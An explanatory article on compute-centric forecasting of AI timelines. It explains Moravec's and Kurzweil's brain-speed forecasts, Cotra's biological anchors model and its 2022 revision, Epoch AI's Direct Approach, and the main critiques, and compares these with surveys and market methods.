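# Compute-centric forecasting of AI timelines: its strengths, its hidden assumptions, and how it compares with surveys and markets

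## What is compute-centric forecasting, and what are the alternatives?

Compute-centric forecasting is a way of estimating when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. The forecaster guesses how much computation it would take to build the AI in question, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. The method goes back to the 1970s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec began comparing computers with the brain, and several of the most widely read forecasts of the 2020s are based on it. The main alternatives are surveys, which collect people's own estimates, and market methods, which infer estimates from prices.

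### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers by trial and error over very many examples, and the total FLOP this takes is the model's training compute. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on the best-known forecast of this type. At this scale people count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs above GPT-3. FLOPS, or FLOP per second, instead measures a machine's speed, which early forecasts used where later ones use total FLOP.

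Counting raw operations understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer trains on four times as many FLOP as last year, and better algorithms make each FLOP as effective as 2.5 of last year's, effective compute has grown tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

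Two more terms complete the vocabulary. The training requirement is the amount of effective compute that a forecaster assumes is enough for the AI in question. An anchor is a known quantity, such as the computation a brain performs, that helps the forecaster guess the requirement. If growth is steady, the forecast is then a division:

years to wait = log₁₀(training requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ OOMs of growth per year

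If the requirement were 10³² FLOP (an invented figure) and the largest training run, now at 10²⁷, grew tenfold each year, the wait would be five years. Real models make the same basic comparison, but they let the growth rate change over time and use probability distributions instead of single numbers.

### What the dates are dates of

Forecasters predict the dates of different events, so their forecasts can differ by years even when they agree about the pace of progress.

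Some forecasters define the event by its effects. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which made the term "transformative AI" (TAI) common in this literature, defines it as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of that report for lay readers, focuses more specifically on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology.

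Others define the event by what the machine can do, and usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as a machine that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, in an email reprinted in Marcus (2024), *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. He considers writing as well as the best human poets a higher standard that might take longer to reach. Legg has since distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal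 AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. His forecast could therefore be given as 2028 or the early 2030s, depending on the definition.

Since 2025, a narrower event, the full automation of coding, has become a popular forecasting target. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calls its version the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather do without its human programmers than without AI help with coding. A system that reaches it might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run, and the group has a separate, later milestone for that, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

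Forecasts of the same event can still report different statistics. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the expected value, both from one probability distribution with a long right tail. Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead assume, rather than predict, that developers will go as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who compares headline years without checking the event, the statistic and the condition is likely to misjudge whether the forecasts disagree.

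### Three families of evidence

Compute-centric models use measured quantities (chip prices, spending, the efficiency of algorithms) to calculate when there will be enough compute to build the AI system being forecast. Most of these quantities have historical data, but there is none for how much compute the system will require, because nobody has built it yet.

Surveys and forecasting panels ask people when they expect AI to reach a given milestone. The respondents may be AI researchers or superforecasters, people whom organisers select for a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. This approach is attractive because respondents can weigh considerations that no equation includes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its main model, objects that most experts seem not to have thought much about the question, and cites a 2023 survey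 whose median year was 2047 or 2116 depending on how the survey described the milestone.

Market-based methods infer forecasts from the prices of prediction contracts or ordinary assets. A prediction contract pays out if a stated event happens by a stated date, so a contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents suggests a probability of around 30%. The contract must define the event precisely enough for someone to settle the bet. Ordinary assets need no such definition. If investors expected AI to make the world much richer within a decade, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should raise long-term interest rates. Economists can check whether those rates have risen, but interest rates and share prices also respond to many other things.

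The families overlap. Metaculus forecasts often appear beside those of prediction markets, but its users submit forecasts rather than trade, so it is closer to a panel. People who answer surveys may have read the compute models. Modellers also usually adjust their models' results using their own judgement before publishing them. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved a model median for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030, partly out of caution. His colleague Eli Lifland moved a model median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and shortages of training data.

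A few methods fit none of the three. The simplest extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It calls this method somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but still gives it some weight.

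### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

Moravec came to the method after finding that even simple computer vision ran hopelessly slowly on the mainframe available in the early 1970s, which implied that doing the work of a whole nervous system was much further off (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). The field believed otherwise. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that researchers lacked the right theory. He joked that it would take 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins.

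Moravec first estimated the brain's speed by counting switching operations. By the mid-1980s, computer-vision programs provided a better basis for the estimate. They needed about 10⁹ operations per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion, and scaling from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons gave 10¹³. In the 1990s Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, states the premise behind this work, that growing computer power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

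In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced a longer trend, plotting computing speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century machines. He found that growth was itself speeding up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to a doubling every year by 2001. The appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) estimates that matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second if a machine only has to reproduce the function of each region. Simulating every connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ (10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second, 10³ calculations per signal). Kurzweil used the lower figure, which makes the forecast ten years earlier at one doubling a year.

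| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | What should happen, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A machine of this speed in about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, book of 1988 | 10¹³ | This speed in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, book of the late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | This speed in a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | This speed for $1,000 around 2023 |
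| Legg, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* | not part of the argument | Roughly human-level AGI: most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |

The table shows when Moravec and Kurzweil expected hardware at a given price, not when they expected the intelligence itself. Kurzweil has said since 1999 that machines will reach human level by 2029. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI as 2010 and his 1999 revision as 2040, but neither date appears in his own account. Price probably explains part of the gap, since supercomputers reach a given speed years before desktop machines do.

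As of the end of 2026, the 2010 date has proved wrong, but Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 are still open and look far less eccentric than they once did. Kurzweil recalls, in remarks collected under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, that several hundred experts came to a Stanford conference in 2000 to discuss his prediction, and that most of them agreed AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are even roughly right, Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions were close.

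*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a surprisingly good track record. That seems fair for the dates, though people remember the early forecasters whose numbers held up. It is less clear that the forecasts did well because they compared chips with brains. Computers reached Moravec's 1988 threshold early. By 2004 a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about six million dollars had passed 10¹³ operations per second, and in 2009 Legg noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards ran at about that speed on matrix arithmetic. Graphics-card arithmetic is not quite what Moravec was counting, but on a generous reading, the $10,000 machine he expected to match the brain was on sale a decade ahead of schedule, without producing anything like human intelligence. Moravec had been too pessimistic about prices and too optimistic about what the hardware would bring, and these errors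 shifted the date in opposite directions. Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card in 2023, cost about $1,600 and managed a little under 10¹⁴ operations per second at standard precision, about two OOMs short of his forecast. That hardly mattered, because the companies training the largest models were spending vastly more than $1,000.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Legg with the other two as someone who forecast from the brain's operations per second, but Legg didn't mention such a count when explaining the forecast in the 2023 interview. After reading Kurzweil around 2001, Legg expected computation and data to grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this would make algorithms able to exploit both increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find some, and that during the 2020s it should become possible to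 train on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. This describes what happened rather well. It is also an argument about incentives, and Legg wrote in the 2009 post that computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. One commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could justify a 90% range only 18 years wide when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends and that those who did had roughly similar estimates, but admitted a likely selection bias.

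### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, shifted the focus from the speed of a brain to the total computation needed to train a model comparable to one. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added AI systems that speed up the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Project's 2025 and 2026 models keep effective compute but no longer use the brain as a reference point. Instead, they set the compute requirement by extrapolating from what AI systems can already do. At first they used only time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. Since August 2026 they have also used revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

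### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of these models say that forecasts based on measured inputs, such as trends in spending or chip prices, depend less on the forecaster's mood than hunches about whether machines will ever "really" understand. The assumptions are also explicit, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the date moves, which isn't possible with a survey respondent's gut feeling. Karnofsky considered Bio Anchors the best available method for a best guess, but thought its complexity and many uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

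Critics reply that the answer depends on inputs that are not measured. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people understand about building minds, which no graph shows. Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress. McCarthy's complaint was similar, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion and expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts may depend mainly on one or two of them, and that those may be rough guesses. On this view, the percentiles in the forecast suggest more precision than it has.

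The modellers concede much of this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses". How much a bad guess matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. An estimate of the compute requirement that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by about ten years if it only doubles each year. If current methods would not produce the AI in question at any scale, as some critics have held, then there is no compute requirement to estimate and the formula can't give a date.

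## How does a compute-centric model turn computation and dollars into a date?

There are no data on how much compute it takes to train transformative AI, so a forecaster has to treat the requirement as a probability distribution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did this in a model with four inputs: the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that need, the price of compute, and the most anyone will spend on a single training run. Price and spending determine how much compute a developer can afford in a given year. The forecast for that year is the probability that this amount meets the requirement, given the algorithms available by then.

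Cotra released the model as a draft. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called the particular estimates "very much in flux" and said that most of the work so far had gone into the framework, which has held up better than the estimates.

### The compute required

For the hypotheses that Cotra considered most likely, the requirement comes from one multiplication:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

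F is the number of FLOP the trained model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of work that would take a person one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much subjective time passes before the model gets feedback on its performance. KPᵅ is the number of training examples, each of length H. It rises with P, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, at a rate Cotra took from experiments on existing networks.

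Her central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She derives P by dividing F by the number of FLOP the model performs per parameter per second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model working at human speed would need to process about 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second.) Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, towards the high end, because researchers would try to keep the number of parameters down. That gives about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

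H is much harder to estimate, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer-service calls might need feedback only once per call, which would make H several minutes. Or it might learn most of the job word by word, since much of the difficulty is in producing sensible English. For abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, H could be years. Cotra considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons. The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds and centres on about 32. At that horizon, a total of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3×10¹³ training examples, or one for every ten parameters. A long horizon multiplies the total FLOP by ten million without changing the size of the network.

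Three other hypotheses estimate the requirement differently. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs over a human life, and the evolution anchor uses the computation performed over all of evolution. The genome anchor uses the multiplication above but assumes the model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
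|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3×10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 3 years | 3×10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 2 years | 3×10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

Each row gives the median of its own broad distribution. Cotra gave the six hypotheses a combined weight of 90% and reserved 10% in case all of them are much too low, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) identifies this combined distribution as the core of the model. Its author praises the report's transparency but doubts that anyone should draw strong conclusions about dates from the model alone.

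The last two columns of the table cover algorithmic progress. The main evidence came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, but not at a transformative task that no one has yet trained a model to do. She also limited the total gain, and set a smaller limit where the compute requirement was already low. She spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

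### The compute a developer can afford

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At that price, a short-horizon run would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year, and a medium-horizon run about 3,000 times as much. She expected compute per dollar to double every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. That rate is slightly faster than the trend from 2010 to 2018 but slower than Moore's law, the older trend in chip performance. She had not consulted any hardware experts, and she trusted the forecast only until about 2040.

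The model starts with spending of $1 billion on the most expensive training run of 2025. Cotra then asked how much a large technology company could raise by 2040 if it believed that transformative AI was within reach. Such companies were worth close to $1 trillion and could perhaps borrow half of that, so a project costing hundreds of billions seemed possible. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which leaves about $100 billion for the run itself. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double roughly every two years. Cotra expected growth to slow after that. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarizes the model's spending growth from 2025 onwards as a single doubling time of 2.5 years, a reading that Cotra confirmed.

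Spending cannot double forever, so the model caps it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which it assumes grows by 3% a year. A country might put 1% of its GDP into an effort like the Manhattan or Apollo project for five years. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of the total, it costs 1% of one year's GDP. For the United States in 2021 that was $233 billion, the threshold used in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, spending reaches the cap in the late 2040s.

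### From four inputs to a probability

For each year, the model multiplies FLOP per dollar by dollars to get the affordable compute, A. Under each hypothesis it then asks how much of the distribution lies at or below A, once algorithmic progress up to that year has lowered the requirement. The answer is a weighted sum:

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirementᵢ in year t ≤ A in year t)

where wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i.

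Here is a rough calculation for 2050 that treats every limit as a hard stop. Compute per dollar has doubled twelve times since 2020, to about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, and spending has reached its cap, which by then is about $550 billion. A developer can therefore afford about 2×10³² FLOP. The medians for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses are all below that figure, so more than half of each distribution counts towards the total. The long-horizon median is still about 50 times too high and the evolution median more than 10,000 times too high, so those two hypotheses contribute little.

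Cotra's full version gives a cumulative probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance for any single year is that year's increase, which averages just under two percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.6 points after that. Epoch AI puts the model's median at 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 when she stated her overall view.

The slowdown after 2050 comes from the limits on spending and algorithmic progress. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, cheaper compute and higher spending each add 0.12 orders of magnitude a year at first, and better algorithms add 0.15, for a total of 0.39, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Once both limits are reached, only cheaper compute and economic growth remain, and they add about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. Even unlimited compute could not raise the probability above 90%, because Cotra reserved the rest for the possibility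 that the anchors are too low.

The model estimates only when a developer could afford the training run. Karnofsky points out that someone also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. But the model also leaves out any help developers get from earlier AI systems, which could earn money or speed up research. Cotra thought these omissions made the forecast too aggressive for the first few years and probably too conservative more than fifty years out.

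### The waiting time under steady growth

Without its caps and probability distributions, Cotra's model reduces to the waiting-time formula given earlier. The model represents better algorithms as a lower compute requirement, while the formula represents them as more effective compute. These are equivalent because halving the requirement has the same effect as doubling the effective compute from each FLOP. A forecaster must count the improvement only once, and must measure both the requirement and present effective compute using algorithms from the same base year.

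Suppose effective compute stood at 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024 and the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, which is nine orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains 0.40 OOMs a year and reaches the requirement in 9 ÷ 0.40, or about 23, years. If it grows 12-fold a year, it gains 1.08 OOMs a year and gets there in about eight years.

| Requirement | Distance from 10²⁷ | At 2.5-fold growth a year | At 12-fold growth a year |
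|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 9 OOMs | about 23 years (2047) | about 8 years (2033) |
| 2×10³² FLOP | 5.3 OOMs | about 13 years (2038) | about 5 years (2029) |

Both requirements fall well inside the range of Cotra's six medians, and both growth rates are defensible. The slower rate is close to her own inputs, and the faster one is close to what past trends suggested soon after she wrote. Epoch AI found that spending on compute for final training runs had grown by 0.49 OOMs a year since 2009. It also estimated in December 2022 that better algorithms were halving the compute needed every nine months, which adds 0.40. With Cotra's 0.12 for cheaper hardware, the total is about one OOM, or tenfold growth, a year. Growth near this rate is one reason a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, as Astral Codex Ten puts it.

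Changing the growth rate moves the date by 14 years in the first row and eight in the second. Changing the requirement moves it by nine years in the slow column and three in the fast one. Going from the lowest of Cotra's six medians (10²⁸) to the highest (10⁴¹) moves the date by more than thirty years at the slow rate and about twelve at the fast one.

The formula assumes constant growth, which is a strong assumption for the fast column. When Epoch AI extended the spending trend, spending reached 1% of American GDP in 2032, about when the 12-fold column reaches 10³⁶. If the requirement were above 10³⁶, developers would have to reach it without rapidly rising budgets.

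### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) explains the change, which she made by revising her overall judgement, not by rerunning the spreadsheet.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | about 8% (model) | about 15% |
| Probability by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
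| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2050 | about 46% (model) | about 60% |

The most important reason was that Cotra now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and it should take shorter horizons because code is plentiful and easy to test.

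Cotra had also changed her mind about how a transformative model must learn. The main argument for long horizons had been that such a model must pick up difficult new skills as efficiently as a person does, and that training it to do so would require thousands of long learning episodes. She had seen little evidence that the compute needed for this kind of training was falling, and she now thought that the first transformative systems could do without it. She therefore put significant weight on a new possibility, that training would take about as much compute as scaling a language model like GPT-3 up to the size of a brain. The horizon in that case is about one second instead of 32, which lowers the compute requirement by another 1.5 OOMs.

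One change corrected the report's underestimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these made compute nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. At the 0.39 OOMs a year implied by her original inputs, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by about two and a half years. Most of the ten-year shift must therefore have come from elsewhere, chiefly from her views on what the AI would need to do and how it would learn, questions that trends in chips and spending could not have settled.

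A few considerations suggested a later date. For example, technology shares had fallen sharply, and a billion-dollar training run by 2025 looked less likely than before.

Readers noticed that the new numbers implied an almost 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that some drop was reasonable because the rapid growth in spending could not last. Once developers were spending tens of billions on a model, further increases would be slow, so if transformative AI had not arrived by then, its yearly probability would fall. Others got quite different dates from the spreadsheet. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each parameter with a value he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

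One commenter in the discussion also found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should make Cotra's forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla research showed that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data, and that they could get better results from the same compute by changing the balance. Cotra treated this as a reason to expect a larger compute requirement, because her method fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now appeared to need more data. The problem disappears if the forecaster fixes the level of performance instead of the size of the network.

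### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, published in May 2023, has the same overall structure as Cotra's. Investment and hardware prices determine the physical FLOP available in each year, algorithmic progress converts this into effective compute, and the model outputs a probability that someone trains transformative AI in that year. It differs in its estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu derived from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its errors.

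The derivation starts with a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text written by people. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Part of the loss is unavoidable because human writing is not fully predictable. The rest is the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, and it shrinks steadily as training compute grows.

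This gap has a second meaning. It equals the average amount of evidence that each token of human writing gives an ideal judge that a person, and not the model, produced it. The evidence adds up over a text, so a smaller gap means that the judge has to read for longer before reaching a verdict. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence:

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 ÷ gap per token

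With a gap of 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, a fairly long paragraph. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the gap has to fall to 0.00022. The forecaster chooses a length of text that corresponds to transformative work, finds the matching gap, and uses the scaling law to calculate how much compute would produce that gap.

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because passing such a test is more than a model needs to do. If even an ideal judge cannot tell a model's papers from those of human scientists, the model can presumably do whatever scientists do by writing papers. But a model could also do excellent science in a style that a judge could easily tell from a human's, and it would fail the test without being any less useful. Real readers are also much worse than an ideal judge at spotting small statistical differences. And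 imitating text is only one way to train a model, so developers may find other ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

The figure is a bound only if the scaling law holds far beyond its tested range and the important parts of the work appear in text. It is also very sensitive to the length of text. The Chinchilla results imply that the gap shrinks roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, so a text ten times as long requires between six and seven more orders of magnitude of compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that delays the date by more than 16 years. If human readers need ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the date moves earlier by a similar amount. This method does not use a comparison with the brain, but the date still depends heavily on a judgement about what counts as transformative work.

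With its default inputs, the model gives a median of 2036, a 70% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. These are averages of five runs by Hadshar, because results vary slightly between runs. Epoch AI describes the defaults as illustrating what well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' overall view.

The median is 16 years earlier than in Cotra's original model, but the new way of estimating the compute requirement explains at most part of the difference. By default, spending on the largest training run grows by 34% to 91% a year, while Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is equivalent to 32%. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI drew on a historical estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 in Cotra's model. These faster growth rates would have made Cotra's date considerably earlier, even with all the biological anchors unchanged.

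## How do the models decide how much compute is enough?

Cotra based the training requirement on six comparisons between AI training and biology, and gave each of them a weight.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, multiplied by about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network running on ten times the brain's FLOP per second, with feedback after about 32 subjective seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
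| Genome | The same running cost, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5×10⁸), with feedback after about five subjective years | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after about nine subjective hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after about one subjective year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
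| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Her other inputs imply initial growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate crossing the range would take 56 years.

She set the weights from the top down, starting with a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution anchor or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor or less. She then gave 5%, 20%, 10% and 30% to the four anchors with the lowest compute requirements, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She thought someone could defend putting 25% on "none of these", but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

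Cotra also used one input from outside biology. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost that little, some company would already have built one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

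### Counting a brain's operations

All six anchors depend on the brain's speed, which Cotra called the most important number to get right. She took it from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it. His central argument is that a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and reproducing the effect of one firing takes perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP, which gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons also do some processing internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much compute as a synaptic firing to dominate the total.

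Carlsmith looked for ways the brain might do much more computation than this, as people who find it mysterious tend to suspect, and considered most of the candidates implausible. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he gives a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, but warns that the science is "very far from settled".

For the three horizon anchors, an error in the estimate of the brain's speed produces a larger error in the training requirement. The speed determines both the number of parameters and the compute needed to run the AI, so the training requirement rises with roughly the 1.8th power of the speed. If the true speed were 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁵, those three medians would rise by 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the forecast date would be about nine years later at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year.

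### The gap between nature and engineering

To estimate an AI model's compute from the brain's, Cotra needed to know how much less efficient human designs are than biological ones. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on her report, had briefly compared technologies with their natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. The human versions tended to be 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse in energy use and 3 to 5 worse in manufacturing cost. Cotra allowed about two orders of magnitude for this gap, then subtracted one because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, so she assumed the model would need about ten times the brain's compute.

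For the lifetime anchor she used a factor of a thousand instead. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, and she thought this total was more like the energy needed to make a device than the energy needed to run one. GPT-3 was evidence for a large factor, since it had already read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and still couldn't do most language-based jobs. But she described the choice of a thousand as somewhat arbitrary.

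Little evidence supports the assumption that this gap is about the same size from one technology to the next. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025, even a participant who defended the biological anchors called the support for this assumption "very small and fragile". That support is mainly an eight-page document. The participant said the claim would be more believable with a fixed rule for choosing what to measure, more pairs of artefacts, and a check on whether the gap was also constant across technologies in 1950 or 2000. Someone would also have to explain why brain size should correspond to network size, when one could equally compare the computation each uses in learning. As far as the discussion shows, no one has done this work.

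### What the weights mean

Cotra's 30% weight on the medium-horizon anchor is her probability that the true compute requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. Some evidence can inform these weights. For example, she estimated the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a network of ordinary proportions, it would have cost about $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If only the genome's worth of parameters mattered, it would have cost about $2 million, so the absence of such a model counted against the genome anchor.

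Most of the weighting was less constrained than this. In the Filan interview, Cotra called it "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and said that almost all the criticism she received was about it. Some readers were sure the lifetime anchor would work, while others thought that nothing using much less compute than evolution would. Outside forecasters have not settled the question either. Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament. The tournament covered hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but not the training requirement.

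Cotra tested how much the weights matter. When she gave all six anchors equal weight, the median and the probability for the next 30 years barely changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different. This is because, by her figures, a developer can afford about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, which exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor. More than half of that anchor's distribution is therefore already affordable, so raising its weight from 5% to 15% adds at least five percentage points to a 2030 probability that was only about 8%, before any offset from the anchors that lose weight. Cotra's employer cared most about whether transformative AI might arrive within 10 to 20 years, and the forecast depends most on her choice of weights at the nearer end of that period.

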